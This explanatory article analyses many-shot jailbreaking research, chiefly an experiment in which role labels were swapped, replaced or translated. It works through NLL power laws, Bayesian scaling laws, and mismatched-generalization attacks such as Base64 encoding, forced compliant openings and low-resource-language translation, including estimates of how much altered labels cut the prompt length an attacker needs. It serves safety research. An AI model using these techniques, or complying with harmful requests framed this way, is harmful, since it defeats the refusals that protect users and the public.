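# Swapped role labels and translation in jailbreak prompts: what they do and why safety training can miss them

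## What are role labels, and how does a many-shot jailbreak use them?

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets an AI model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. Many jailbreaks depend on their content, such as a cover story or a false claim of authority. Others change only the prompt's form, for instance its role labels, which are the words or symbols that mark who is speaking in a conversation. In April 2024, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a jailbreak that fills a prompt with invented conversations. It seemed to work even better when they swapped, replaced or translated the role labels. They suggested that prompts with altered labels may lie outside the data used for safety training, the fine-tuning that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests.

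### One stream of text

A language model receives a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words or symbols) and predicts the next one. Chat models work the same way, and Hugging Face's documentation page *Chat templates* describes a chat as "still just a sequence of tokens". Developers make a chat model by training a base model on a very large body of text, then fine-tuning it on text formatted as messages. The software around the model stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role and some content. A chat template is a fixed layout that turns this list into the single text the model receives.

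The text interface that Anthropic offered at the time of Claude 2 marked each turn of a conversation with a plain-text label. If a user asked what 2 + 2 is, got an answer, and then asked about 9 / 2, the text would begin with "Human:" and the first question. After a blank line came "Assistant:" and the answer, "2 + 2 = 4". After another blank line came "Human:" and the second question, and the text ended with a bare "Assistant:", which cued the model to write its reply. Hugging Face warns that without such a cue, a model may continue the user's message. According to Anthropic's *Legacy API* guide, the interface rejected prompts that did not begin with a "Human:" turn and end with an "Assistant:" turn. The labels were ordinary characters that anyone could type.

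Most newer templates use special tokens, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines as reserved vocabulary entries that carry structural meaning and no linguistic content. In the format that OpenAI (2025) published for its gpt-oss models, the same conversation opens with a reserved start symbol (number 200006 in the vocabulary), followed by the word "user". A second symbol (200008) separates this header from the question, and a third (200007) closes the message. The answer is wrapped the same way, with "assistant" in the header and an extra marker to show that it is a final answer and not reasoning. After the second question, the text stops at a start symbol and the word "assistant", which is again the cue to reply. If a user types out a special token, properly configured software encodes the characters as ordinary text, so the user cannot forge the reserved symbol, but the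 role name between the symbols is an ordinary word.

Templates differ between models, even those that share a base. Hugging Face gives the example of two chat models built on Mistral-7B, one of which puts markers around only the user's messages, while the other labels both speakers. According to the documentation, such models would perform drastically worse with the wrong markers. Plain-text labels are still used too. *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026) lists the templates of five open models, of which DeepSeek-7B-Chat uses the plain words "User:" and "Assistant:" and the other four use tags, brackets or special tokens.

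### How safety training uses the labels

A role label identifies the speaker and indicates how the model should treat the text. According to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), a user label is meant to mark outside text that may be hostile and needs a response, and an assistant label the model's own output, which it should trust and continue. Labels also determine which instructions take priority. In OpenAI's format, when instructions conflict, system messages override developer messages, which override user messages.

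Models learn what these labels mean during fine-tuning. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, explain that fine-tuning trains the model to produce the text in the assistant's turns, which usually shows it following instructions within its limits on harmful output. The user's turns come from some other process and may contain harmful requests, rude words or typos. The model has to cope with such text without learning to produce it.

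The way models are trained reflects this division. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer adjusts the model's weights to make example answers more probable. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer* documentation defines the loss, the quantity that training reduces, as the sum of −log p over the target tokens, where p is the probability the model gave each token based on everything before it. A setting restricts the sum to the assistant's replies. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) describes a fine-tuning stage that left every token of the system prompt and the user's message out of the loss. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a loss over every assistant turn for the version of Mellum 2 that answers directly, but over only the final assistant turn for the version that reasons first.

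Reward-based training follows the same layout, since the model writes a reply in the assistant's position and a scoring model rewards or penalises it. Both kinds of training therefore teach the model to refuse in one particular arrangement: a user label, a harmful request, an assistant label, then the refusal. The request affects what the model learns, but only as context.

The training can also affect what a model predicts in the user's turn. Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, tested this with prompts in which a user announces that a coin flip will decide whether the assistant gets a harmless or a harmful task. Each prompt ends just before the user types the result. Base models gave the two outcomes roughly even odds. After fine-tuning, Qwen 2.5 14B put about 83% on the outcome that led to the harmless task, while Llama 3.1 8B put only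 about 54% there. Standard fine-tuning computes no loss on the user's words, yet a preference belonging to the assistant still affected how the models predicted them. The effect varied a great deal between models, so it is hard to say in general how closely what a model learns in training is tied to the assistant's label.

### Many-shot jailbreaking

Language models can also learn a pattern from the prompt, with no change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. In Ackerman and Panickssery's example, the prompt lists English words with their French translations, and the model then translates the next English word into French. Each example in such a prompt is called a shot.

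Many-shot jailbreaking uses this ability to get around safety training. The prompt contains many invented exchanges in which an assistant goes along with requests it ought to refuse, followed by the attacker's real request. Because the invented answers are labelled as the assistant's, they look like a record of what the model has already done, and the model tends to continue in the same way. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a summary for general readers, links the attack to the growth of the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. At the start of 2023 this was around 4,000 tokens, about the length of a long essay. A little over a year later, some models could take in a million tokens.

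Anil, Durmus and colleagues give the full results in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, a paper that appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2024. They ran most of their tests on Claude 2.0, a model from 2023, and sent each invented dialogue as a single query through the API. Consumer products such as ChatGPT and Claude.ai did not let users insert such dialogue histories. For the harmful requests, they also used Claude 2.0 to judge whether each response was a refusal. Its judgments matched human labels about 98% of the time on a set of 2,000 responses. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses in four categories of request.

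| Category | 4 shots | 8 shots | 32 shots | 128 shots | 205 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent or hateful content | 0.00 | 0.39 | 3.91 | 28.91 | 39.06 |
| Deception | 0.39 | 1.17 | 18.36 | 51.17 | 72.66 |
| Discrimination | 0.39 | 0.78 | 8.20 | 64.45 | 67.58 |
| Illegal or regulated goods | 0.00 | 0.00 | 11.72 | 39.84 | 57.42 |

Anil and colleagues found that the attack never worked with five shots. By 205 shots it succeeded in 39% to 73% of cases, depending on the category, and the rates were still rising in prompts of nearly 70,000 tokens. The number of shots needed depends heavily on the behaviour. In a separate test, the examples showed an assistant insulting people who had asked innocent questions, and Claude 2.0 began giving insulting replies more than half the time at around 8 shots. On yes-or-no questions designed to detect psychopathic traits, Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4,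 Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B all gave the undesirable answer nearly every time once the prompt was long enough.

These percentages can't be assumed to hold for current systems. When Anthropic published the work, it said it had already put some mitigations in place. More recently, Ye and colleagues reported success rates of 0 to 4% for bare harmful requests and standard jailbreaks on six OpenAI models, including GPT-5, although those figures are not specific to many-shot prompts.

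### Measuring an attack that rarely succeeds

Success rates are easy to understand, but they can miss large relative changes when successes are rare. Every percentage in the table is a multiple of about 0.39, which is what one success in 256 attempts would give. If the chance of a harmful answer rose a hundredfold, from one in a million to one in ten thousand, a test of that size would most likely record zero successes both times.

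Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the negative log-likelihood, or NLL. They computed the probability the model assigned to a harmful answer written in advance, given the n example exchanges and the final question. The NLL is the average of −log P(answer | examples, question) over many such prompts. With natural logarithms, an answer has an NLL of 0 if its probability is one, 0.69 if it is one half, 4.6 if it is one in a hundred, and 13.8 if it is one in a million. Apart from the averaging, supervised fine-tuning minimises the same quantity for the answers a developer wants.

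The measure detects changes long before the model produces any harmful text. It also takes little compute, since one pass through a prompt with many exchanges gives a reading for each answer. But it requires access to the model's probabilities, which the researchers didn't have for Google DeepMind's models, so they had to leave those models out of the comparison.

NLL is a proxy, as Ackerman and Panickssery call it. It measures how likely a model is to produce one exact wording, but the model can give a harmful answer in many others. In the insult tests, Anil and colleagues summed the NLL over all the tokens of an answer and got totals on the order of 100, which means that any exact text is extremely unlikely even when insults in general are common. In most of the experiments, the target answers also came from the same collection as the examples, so NLL could fall partly because the model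 picked up their style and length, even if it was no more willing to comply.

As the number of shots n increased, the NLL followed a power law:

NLL = C n^(−α) + K

C sets the starting height of the curve, because at one shot the first term equals C whatever the value of α. The exponent α sets how quickly the NLL falls as examples are added. Each doubling of n multiplies the first term by 2^(−α), so with an α of 0.1, each doubling reduces that term by about 7%. K is the floor that the curve approaches as n grows. If K is zero, enough examples will bring the NLL arbitrarily close to zero, making a harmful answer almost certain. If K is positive, some resistance remains however long the prompt becomes.

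When K is zero, the law is a straight line on a plot with logarithmic scales on both axes, because log NLL = log C − α log n. The intercept is the line's starting height, and the slope is how steeply it descends. A lower line is less safe because a lower NLL means the model assigns the harmful answer a higher probability. A steeper descent is also less safe because the NLL then falls faster as the attacker adds examples.

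Anil and colleagues found similar power laws when models learned harmless tasks, such as answering trivia and logic questions, from examples. They took this as some evidence that many-shot jailbreaking uses the same mechanisms as ordinary in-context learning. If so, developers may find it difficult to remove the weakness without damaging a model's ability to learn from examples. Ackerman and Panickssery later reproduced the power law for jailbreaks on a different model, Llama 3.1 8B.

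In the tests on Claude models, ordinary safety training raised the line without making it less steep. The paper's main text and plotted curves have the intercept increasing, although one figure caption has it decreasing. Raising the line still gives a good deal of protection. When K is zero, the number of shots needed to bring the NLL down to a target T is (C/T)^(1/α). If α were 0.1, a value chosen only for illustration, a 10% increase in C would multiply the number of shots by 1.1^10, or about 2.6. An attacker who changed the prompt in a way that lowered C by 10% would need only about a third as many shots.

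## What happened when the labels were swapped, replaced or translated?

A many-shot prompt repeats the same two role labels, which makes it easy to recognise. Anil and colleagues pointed out that a developer could monitor for this repetition and have the model refuse. An attacker would then have to format the dialogue differently, so the researchers tested whether the attack still worked in other formats.

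### Three altered formats

The researchers compared the standard layout with three others. In one, they swapped the labels, so that the user's label marked the assistant's text and vice versa. In another, they replaced the labels with "Question" and "Answer". The third used translation into another language, but the two versions of the paper differ on what the researchers translated.

The examples came from Anil and colleagues' "opportunities to insult" dataset, which contains 568 harmless questions and remarks that people wrote while helping to collect training data for an earlier project. One person asks whether the assistant knows anything about Cantonese opera, and another mentions wanting to buy a guitar. A model trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones then wrote an insulting reply to each, and the researchers checked by hand that the replies contained insults.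 In the standard format, the opera question appears under the user's label and the insulting reply under the assistant's. The swapped format exchanges the two labels.

The researchers measured the NLL of the insulting replies. In their published procedure, they shuffle the question-answer pairs, take a run of consecutive pairs as the first prompt, and shift the run by one pair to make each new prompt. They add up the NLL of every token in each answer, then average these totals across the prompts. The results for different numbers of shots therefore use largely the same pairs, which reduces random variation but adds some bias.

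Anil and colleagues presented the results in a short paragraph and a small plot with one line for each of the four formats. They reported that the changes substantially affected the intercept but did not substantially change the slope, and concluded that an attacker who had to abandon the usual labels could still jailbreak the model with a long enough prompt. They added that the changes appeared to make the attack more effective, meaning the lines for the altered formats lay below the standard one.

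Similar slopes suggest that Claude 2.0 learned to insult people about as quickly with unfamiliar labels as with familiar ones, even though one might expect unfamiliar labels to make the pattern harder to follow.

But a steady slope is common in this paper. The four categories of harmful request had similar exponents despite their very different content, and safety training mostly changed the intercept. The clearest exception was model size, since larger models in the Claude 2.0 family tended to have steeper lines. A change in the intercept but not the slope therefore doesn't distinguish altered labels from other changes.

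### What did the researchers translate?

In their April 2024 preprint, Anil and colleagues wrote that they had translated "the dialogues" into a different language. In the version published at NeurIPS later that year, they wrote that they had translated the user and assistant labels. They did not name the language in either description.

These would be very different experiments. Translating two labels changes a few words in each exchange and leaves the questions and insults in English, whereas translating the dialogues changes nearly everything the model reads. In the second case, a lower line might have to do with how well safety training carries over to other languages. A reader of the preprint could therefore take the result as early evidence about multilingual jailbreaks, while a reader of the NeurIPS version would see only a test of formatting.

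The difference also affects whether the lines can be compared. The procedure sums the NLL over all the tokens of an answer, so the total depends on how many tokens the answer has. Suppose, for illustration, that an English insult has 50 tokens with an average NLL of 2.6, for a total of 130. At the same average, a translation with 65 tokens would total 169 and one with 40 tokens would total 104, even though the model's tendency to produce insults would be the same in each case.

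An effect of this kind could even look like the reported result. If translation multiplied every total NLL by the same factor m, log NLL would change by log m at every number of shots, so the line on a log-log plot would move up or down without changing slope. Tokenisers, which split text into tokens, often break other languages into more pieces than English, which would push the line up. The average NLL per token could also rise or fall, so it is hard to predict where a line for translated dialogues would end up.

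The labels-only description is more likely to be right. The plot has the same axis marks, legend and caption in both versions of the paper. In the caption, the researchers describe the changes as departures from the user and assistant labels used in fine-tuning. This suggests that they corrected the wording and kept the experiment. If so, the answers were the same English text in all four formats, so differences in length cannot explain why the lines moved. The experiment would also provide no evidence on whether translating a harmful request makes a model less likely to refuse it.

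### How much does a lower intercept help an attacker?

When a line is nearly flat, a small drop in its intercept can have the same effect as adding many examples. The drop may therefore matter more than it appears to on the plot, where the vertical axis is labelled at 120 and 140.

Suppose the NLL follows the power law with K equal to zero. In the standard format, n shots give an NLL of C n^(−α). In an altered format with a lower starting height C′ and the same exponent, n′ shots give C′ n′^(−α). Setting the two equal and solving for n′ gives

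n′ = n (C′/C)^(1/α)

The exponent 1/α magnifies small changes in C. If α is 0.05, then 1/α is 20, so a 5% fall in C multiplies the number of shots needed by 0.95^20, or about 0.36. About 36 shots in the altered format would then match 100 in the standard one. For example, if C is 140 for the standard format and 133 for the altered one, both sets of shots bring the NLL down to about 111.

These values are illustrative, because Anil and colleagues did not give fitted values of C or α for each format. The scale of their plot suggests that an α of about 0.05 is realistic. The horizontal axis is labelled at 2, 8 and 32 shots, and a line that fell from 140 to 120 between 2 and 32 shots would have an α of about 0.056.

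The table shows how many shots in an altered format would match 100 standard shots, for several values of α and several decreases in C.

| α | C falls by 2% | C falls by 5% | C falls by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 67 | 36 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 82 | 60 | 35 |
| 0.2 | 90 | 77 | 59 |
| 0.5 | 96 | 90 | 81 |

The saving is large when α is small but modest when α is large, because each new example has a larger effect on a steep line, so a lower starting point replaces fewer examples. The formula still holds for positive K if K and α are the same in both formats, because K then cancels out of the equation.

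A reduction of this size could matter because context windows are limited. Anil and colleagues' longest prompts for harmful requests had 205 shots and nearly 70,000 tokens, or around 340 tokens per shot. At that length, using 36 shots instead of 100 would shorten the prompt by about 22,000 tokens. A change of format could therefore make an attack possible on a model whose context window would otherwise be too short. The researchers made a similar point about combining many-shot prompts with other jailbreaks, which can also lower the intercept.

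The same sensitivity makes it unwise to estimate how many shots the altered labels saved in the actual experiment. With an α of 0.05, a 2% error in the height of one line would change the estimated number of shots by about a third or a half, depending on the direction of the error, and nobody can read a small plot that precisely.

The estimate also depends on the power law being the right description. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) proposes an alternative with separate terms for the model's prior, which is how probable a behaviour is before the model has seen any examples, and for how efficiently the model learns from them. In tests on GPT-2 models, the new law was about as accurate as existing ones. A natural reading of the formatting result under this law is that altered labels would raise the prior for insulting replies and leave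 the efficiency of learning roughly unchanged.

On this reading, new labels can reduce the number of examples needed in a different way. Suppose, as a large simplification, that the assistant is either insulting or polite, and that each example is r times as probable if the assistant is insulting. After n examples, the odds of an insulting assistant are the prior odds multiplied by r^n. If new labels multiply the prior odds by f, they replace log f / log r examples, whatever the length of the prompt. With f equal to 10 and r equal to 1.1, that is about 24 examples. Under the power law, the labels instead replace a fixed proportion of the examples, so the number replaced grows with the length of the prompt. The two predictions could differ a lot for prompts with hundreds of examples.

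Arora and colleagues also used fine-tuning to suppress an unwanted behaviour, then tried to bring it back with examples in the prompt. Their laws accurately predicted when the behaviour would return. This fits Anil and colleagues' finding that safety training raised the line without making it less steep.

### Limits of the experiment

The biggest gap is that Anil and colleagues did not report how often the model gave insulting replies in each format. NLL is most useful when successes are rare, but in the standard format Claude 2.0 gave insulting replies more than 90% of the time at 256 shots. The researchers already checked for insults automatically by asking Claude 2.0 whether a reply was rude or mean. Success rates for the three altered formats would have directly tested whether the attack became more effective.

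The paper does report success rates for some other changes to the prompt. It plots the percentage of harmful responses when the examples came from different topics than the final request. For many-shot prompts combined with a separate jailbreak, it plots both this percentage and the NLL, and both show that the combination was more effective. For the altered labels, it reports only the NLL.

It is hard to tell from the NLL alone how much the model's behaviour changed. If the total NLL is 130, which is in the range of the plot, a 5% fall is 6.5 and makes the exact reply about 665 times as probable (e^6.5 ≈ 665). If that reply has 50 tokens, the fall is only 0.13 per token, so each token becomes about 14% more probable on average. The model might have become more willing to insult the user, or slightly better at predicting the style of these particular insults.

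Later work also suggests that success may not always rise smoothly with the number of examples. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. GPT-4o judged whether the attacks succeeded on 50 clearly harmful requests. When the prompt also contained an instruction that encouraged harmful answers, the success rate first peaked at around 512 to 1,024 tokens, then fell as the researchers added more examples, and recovered near the maximum length.

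The content of the examples mattered less than one would expect if the models were simply copying a harmful pattern. On the Llama models, harmless questions and answers were at least as effective as harmful ones. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B before instruction tuning, where harmful examples produced more harmful answers than harmless ones did. Kim and colleagues concluded that context length was the main factor, ahead of the number of examples.

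Their set-up differed from Anil and colleagues', particularly in the added instruction. With a harmless instruction, the models mostly resisted until the prompt was very long. The results still complicate the calculation of shots saved. If success can fall as examples are added, a format that reaches a given NLL with 36 shots instead of 100 may not reach the same success rate.

The formatting experiment also used only one model, Claude 2.0, so the result may not hold for others. Ackerman and Panickssery tested insults from the same source on Llama 3.1 8B and replaced the standard labels with random but plausible ones. The slope stayed at −0.013, in line with the earlier finding, but the attack became weaker. With 48 shots, the model gave inappropriate answers 54% to 73% of the time, depending on which of two AI judges scored them, compared with 96% to 97% for the standard labels. With only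 4 shots there was no consistent difference. The rates were 40% to 51% with the random labels and 42% with the standard ones.

Altered labels do not always help the attacker. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that this small model had trouble interpreting the new ones. If they are right, a more capable model might be more vulnerable because it could interpret them. Differences in the prompts could matter too. Llama marks its roles with special tokens, while Claude 2.0 used plain text, and random labels may be harder to interpret than "Question" and "Answer".

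Finally, rudeness is a mild form of misbehaviour, and the questions in this dataset were harmless. The model had to avoid copying a pattern of rude replies, but it had no harmful request to detect. Safety training may work differently when the request itself is dangerous, and Anil and colleagues did not test the altered labels on their four categories of harmful request.

### The suggested explanation

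Anil and colleagues only briefly explain the apparent increase in effectiveness, saying it was "possibly because the changed prompts are out-of-distribution" relative to the safety training data. In other words, the model may have learned to behave well in conversations with the usual labels, and this training had less effect when the labels were different. The NeurIPS version adds only that the model's internal representations of the replacement labels come to resemble those of the real ones over the course of a prompt.

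Gaps in the training data are a plausible explanation, but the experiment did not test it. The researchers did not compare the altered formats with those in Claude 2.0's training data, or check whether less similar formats lowered the NLL more. Nor did they compare the size of the effect before and after safety training. If altered labels lowered the NLL just as much in a model without safety training, gaps in the training data could not be the reason.

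Alternatively, unfamiliar labels may simply make the model less certain about what comes next. In a separate test on the insult data, Anil and colleagues varied the temperature. A temperature above 1 spreads probability more evenly over possible next tokens, so unlikely tokens become more probable. Raising it to 1.3 lowered the intercept, but by much less than reinforcement learning had raised it. If strange labels also spread the model's predictions more evenly, insults could become more probable along with many other unlikely replies, even if the model were no more willing to insult in particular.

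The published procedure scores every answer in the prompt, so if the researchers swapped the labels throughout the swapped format, every insult they scored there was under the user's label. Users are sometimes rude, and a model trained on real conversations should expect that. A lower NLL might then show only that Claude 2.0 expected ruder text from users than from itself, not whether it would insult a user when replying as the assistant. This would not explain the results for the other two formats, in which no insult appeared under the usual user label. The three lines may therefore have moved for different reasons, although Anil and colleagues offered a single explanation.

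## What does it mean to say that these prompts lie outside the safety training data?

The suggestion that the altered prompts are out of distribution can mean several things, which lead to different predictions. The prompts may also work for reasons unrelated to gaps in safety training.

### What safety training leaves open

Safety training adjusts a model's weights, θ, to reduce an average loss:

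L(θ) = average of ℓ(θ, x) over the prompts x in the safety data

The loss ℓ is small when the model responds to x as the developer wants, for instance by refusing a harmful request. If only one training prompt in 100,000 has a certain format, failing on all such prompts barely raises the training loss, and if none has that format, failing on them doesn't raise it at all. Two models could therefore have the same training loss but behave differently when the labels are "Question" and "Answer".

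What a model does with such a prompt depends partly on how well its safety training generalises. Refusals usually carry over to new wordings and topics, because training changes weights that the model uses for other prompts too. The response also depends on what the model kept from pretraining, which taught it to continue almost any kind of text. Some training methods deliberately preserve this ability. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) notes that the objective OpenAI used for InstructGPT, an earlier model, penalised moving away from the base model and included a term for loss on pretraining text.

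Calling the prompts with altered labels "out of distribution" should mean that they differ from the safety training prompts in a way that affects refusal. Being new is not enough, because nearly every prompt that users type is missing from the safety data and models still refuse most of the harmful ones. The standard many-shot prompt was probably also unusual, since few training conversations would contain dozens of insults from the assistant. The formatting experiment therefore compared one unusual prompt with others that also had unusual labels.

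### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

Wei and colleagues proposed two reasons why safety training fails, and later papers still use both. They call one "competing objectives". Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. For example, a user can tell the model to open its reply with cheerful agreement. The model has learned to follow harmless-looking instructions, and a refusal would be very unlikely text after such an opening.

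Wei and colleagues tested this on 32 harmful requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing. GPT-4 gave an on-topic answer to 3% of the requests on their own and 22% with the instruction added. When the required opening was only "Hello!", the rate was 6%, so the wording of the opening mattered. Claude v1.3 did not comply in any of the three conditions.

The other reason is "mismatched generalization". Pretraining covers many more kinds of text than safety training, so a model has abilities that its safety training did not cover. The main example is Base64, an encoding that turns data into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Large models learned to read it during pretraining, but their developers probably never trained them to refuse requests written in it. When the researchers encoded the requests and asked for encoded replies, GPT-4 complied with 34% of them and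 Claude v1.3 with 38%. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with only 3%, and 91% of its replies were unclear because it could not read the encoding. A model can have this weakness only if it understands the unusual prompt, which is one reason Wei and colleagues expected larger models to have more such gaps.

When only the request was encoded in Base64, the success rates fell to 9% for GPT-4 and zero for Claude v1.3, so unfamiliar input was usually not enough on its own. Wei and colleagues note that the start of an encoded reply also influences whether the model refuses, much as the cheerful opening does. They had no access to the companies' training data, and they describe their evidence for both explanations as indirect.

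The claim about role labels describes a case of mismatched generalization. A capable model can follow a dialogue between "Question" and "Answer", but it may not have learned to behave safely in one. Many-shot prompting fits competing objectives better, because the model has learned both to continue patterns and to refuse harmful requests, and a long run of examples makes it more likely to continue the pattern. The two categories overlap, though, because many-shot prompts may also be longer than most prompts in the safety data.

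An experiment with a small transformer suggests that examples in a prompt can undo a learned refusal without any change of format. In *Polynomial Regression as a Task for Understanding In-context Learning*, Wilcoxson, Svendgård and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with about 1.2 million parameters to predict points on a curve p(x) from other points on it. They then fine-tuned it to cap its predictions at a threshold T, as a stand-in for refusal. The more uncapped points they put in the context, the more likely the model was to exceed the cap. Every prompt was a list of number pairs, so an unfamiliar layout could not have been the cause. The researchers acknowledge that the link to language models rests only on similar behaviour.

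A many-shot prompt with altered labels may therefore exploit both weaknesses. Anil and colleagues combined many-shot prompts with other jailbreaks, including a competing-objectives attack from Wei and colleagues. Adding that attack also lowered the NLL, so we can't tell from a lower NLL which weakness is responsible.

### Three versions of the hypothesis

In the simplest version of this claim, the safety data contained no refusals in the altered format, so the model never learned to refuse there. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) makes a more general version of this argument, that safety training uses relatively little data and tends to overfit the patterns in it. If this is right, formats that resemble the training data less should weaken refusals more. A developer could check this by searching that data. Swapped labels fit this explanation less neatly because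 both labels are familiar and only their assignment to speakers is new.

Another version concerns particular template tokens. If the same tokens preceded every refusal during training, the model may have learned to refuse only when it sees both a harmful request and those tokens. *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (2024) suggests that fine-tuning on very specific templates may explain why adding one character to a prompt can break a model's refusals. On this account, the model would refuse a harmful request in a bizarre prompt that kept the tokens in place, but might answer one in an ordinary-looking prompt that did not. Using "Question" and "Answer" replaces the usual labels, while swapping keeps them but puts them in the wrong positions.

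In the remaining version, the prompts resemble web text. "Question" and "Answer" appear in exam papers, help pages and forums, where the person answering is not a polite AI assistant, so these labels may bring back behaviour from pretraining. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) combines this idea with coverage. It describes mismatched generalization as a failure of the safeguards to cover a query, which lets the model produce harmful output based on its pretraining data.

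Invented labels are missing from the safety data but also rare on the web. They should therefore help an attacker if coverage is what matters, but much less if web resemblance is. When Ackerman and Panickssery tried random labels on a small Llama model, the attack became weaker. This fits web resemblance better, although the labels may simply have made the prompt harder for the model to interpret.

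### Predictions

If a gap in safety training is the cause, altered labels should make the model more likely to answer a harmful request even when the prompt contains few examples or none. If the effect appeared only after dozens of examples, learning from the prompt would be a better explanation. Anil and colleagues' formatting plot cannot distinguish between these explanations, because its logarithmic axis cannot show zero examples and the requests were harmless.

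The effect should also shrink when a developer adds the altered format to safety training. Testing whether the model then refuses in other formats too would help distinguish the three versions. If coverage was the only problem, training on refusals written under "Question" and "Answer" should fix that format and similar ones. If the model relies on template tokens, it might just learn a second set, and the developer would need to vary the labels widely before refusal stopped depending on them.

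A developer could also add only harmless conversations in the new format, which would teach the model that it is still an assistant under the new labels without giving it any refusals to copy. If the model then refused harmful requests again, it must have been treating the format as ordinary web text. If it still complied, the more likely problem would be the lack of refusal examples in that format.

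Finally, a model without safety training should not show the effect, because it has no learned refusals for the swapped labels to weaken.

### The missing control

NLL falls whenever a text becomes easier to predict, whatever the reason, so the decisive control is to test a model without safety training. New labels might make short English replies more predictable in general, including rude ones. Kim and colleagues found that the NLL of harmful answers on Llama 3.1 8B fell steadily as they added examples, while the attack's success rate stayed close to zero for most numbers of examples. This is partly why they used success rates in their main experiments.

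Suppose that altered labels lower the NLL of an insult from 140 to 133 in a safety-trained model. If they also lower it from 110 to 103 in the same model before safety training, the whole drop of 7 has some other cause. If the earlier model stays at 110, the drop depends on safety training. A researcher would therefore calculate

(drop in NLL with safety training) − (drop in NLL without it)

which is 0 in the first case and 7 in the second. The researcher should choose the scale in advance. A 5% fall is 7 when the NLL starts at 140 but only 5.5 when it starts at 110, so the two falls match on a log-log plot and differ on an ordinary one. Plain differences are easier to interpret, since a drop of 7 always makes the exact text about 1,100 times as probable.

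The best comparison is a model that follows instructions and knows the usual labels but has not learned to refuse. A base model is less suitable because it may have learned little about what "user" and "assistant" mean, so changing them might have no effect. Anil and colleagues had a suitable model, which they used to write their harmful examples. They also measured the NLL of insults at several stages of supervised and reinforcement learning. Testing the altered formats at those stages would have provided much of this control.

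No published study appears to have run this control on altered role labels. Kim and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B before instruction tuning, but they varied the content of the examples, not the labels. Arora and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of the same model and found that alignment lowered the prior probability of harmful behaviour but not the model's ability to learn it from examples. They also left role labels out of the comparison.

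Researchers have used similar designs for questions unrelated to refusal. In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) asked eight pairs of base and instruction-tuned models to describe themselves. The base models received the prompts as plain text, and the tuned models received them both as plain text and in their chat templates. The table shows how often the models denied having feelings or abilities and how often they claimed to have experiences.

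| Condition | Disclaimers | Claims of experience |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, plain text | 12% | 5.5% |
| Tuned model, plain text | 36% | 15% |
| Tuned model, chat template | 53% | 1% |

The disclaimers and the models' internal activations both fit the idea that removing the template partly restores pretrained behaviour. Maczan drew a line from the average activation of the base model to that of the tuned model with its template, and the tuned model without the template fell 38% of the way along it. But the tuned model without the template claimed experiences nearly three times as often as the base model did, so removing the template did not simply return the models to their earlier state. Refusals might show a similar mixture if tested.

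Maczan did not run the base models with a chat template, but *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) tests both base and aligned models in plain and chat formats. Its prompts end with a decision for the model to complete. Repeating this four-way comparison with harmful requests instead of decisions, and altered labels instead of plain text, would test whether the labels affect refusal.

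### Could the model be learning faster from the examples?

Anil and colleagues found that altering the labels changed the slope of the line little, which suggests that the model doesn't learn faster from the examples when the labels are altered. It might have, since entries marked "Question" and "Answer" look like a set of worked examples, which the model may copy more readily than a conversation. But faster learning should make the line steeper.

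Arora and colleagues' Bayesian law shows more exactly how the explanations differ. With two possible behaviours, harmful and harmless, the probability of another harmful example after n of them is

p(n) = (ρ₁ P₁^(En+1) + ρ₂ P₂^(En+1)) / (ρ₁ P₁^(En) + ρ₂ P₂^(En))

Here ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the prior probabilities of the harmful and harmless behaviours, and they sum to one. P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities of a harmful example under each behaviour, and E is how efficiently the model learns from examples. A gap in safety training would raise ρ₁. Faster learning would raise E, and more predictable text would raise P₁ or P₂.

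With no examples, E drops out of the formula, leaving ρ₁P₁ + ρ₂P₂. An effect that appears without examples therefore cannot come from faster learning. It could still come from the prior or the predictability of the text, so the comparison with an untrained model is also necessary.

The Bayesian law has some support. Arora and colleagues fitted several laws to the first 5% of each learning curve in small models trained on artificial data. The Bayesian law predicted the rest best, with an average error of 0.049 compared with 0.062 for the power law. But its parameters may not separate neatly in practice. In these models, light fine-tuning mostly changed the priors, while heavier fine-tuning also changed how probable the examples were under each behaviour.

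### Could poor language skills explain the effect of translation?

Translating a whole request into a language the model handles poorly can make an attack look weaker than it is, because a model that cannot write coherently in a language cannot give a useful harmful answer in it. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) found that, among models without official support for other languages, attacks generally worked better in Chinese and Italian than in Bengali and Swahili. According to the paper, the low success in Swahili probably reflects a lack of ability rather than robust safety training. Among models that did support several languages, such as Gemma 3 and Qwen2, attacks succeeded relatively often in Arabic and Korean, which have a moderate amount of training data. Mismatched generalization would predict this result, because the models understood these languages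 but may have had little safety training in them.

Translation quality matters too. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026), harmful responses increased by 12.3% in isiXhosa and 12.7% in isiZulu when native speakers replaced an automated translation pipeline. The paper attributes the earlier failed jailbreaks more to poor translations than to safety guardrails. But translation quality was not the only thing that changed. The speakers also differed in how they conducted the conversations, and some did no better than the pipeline.

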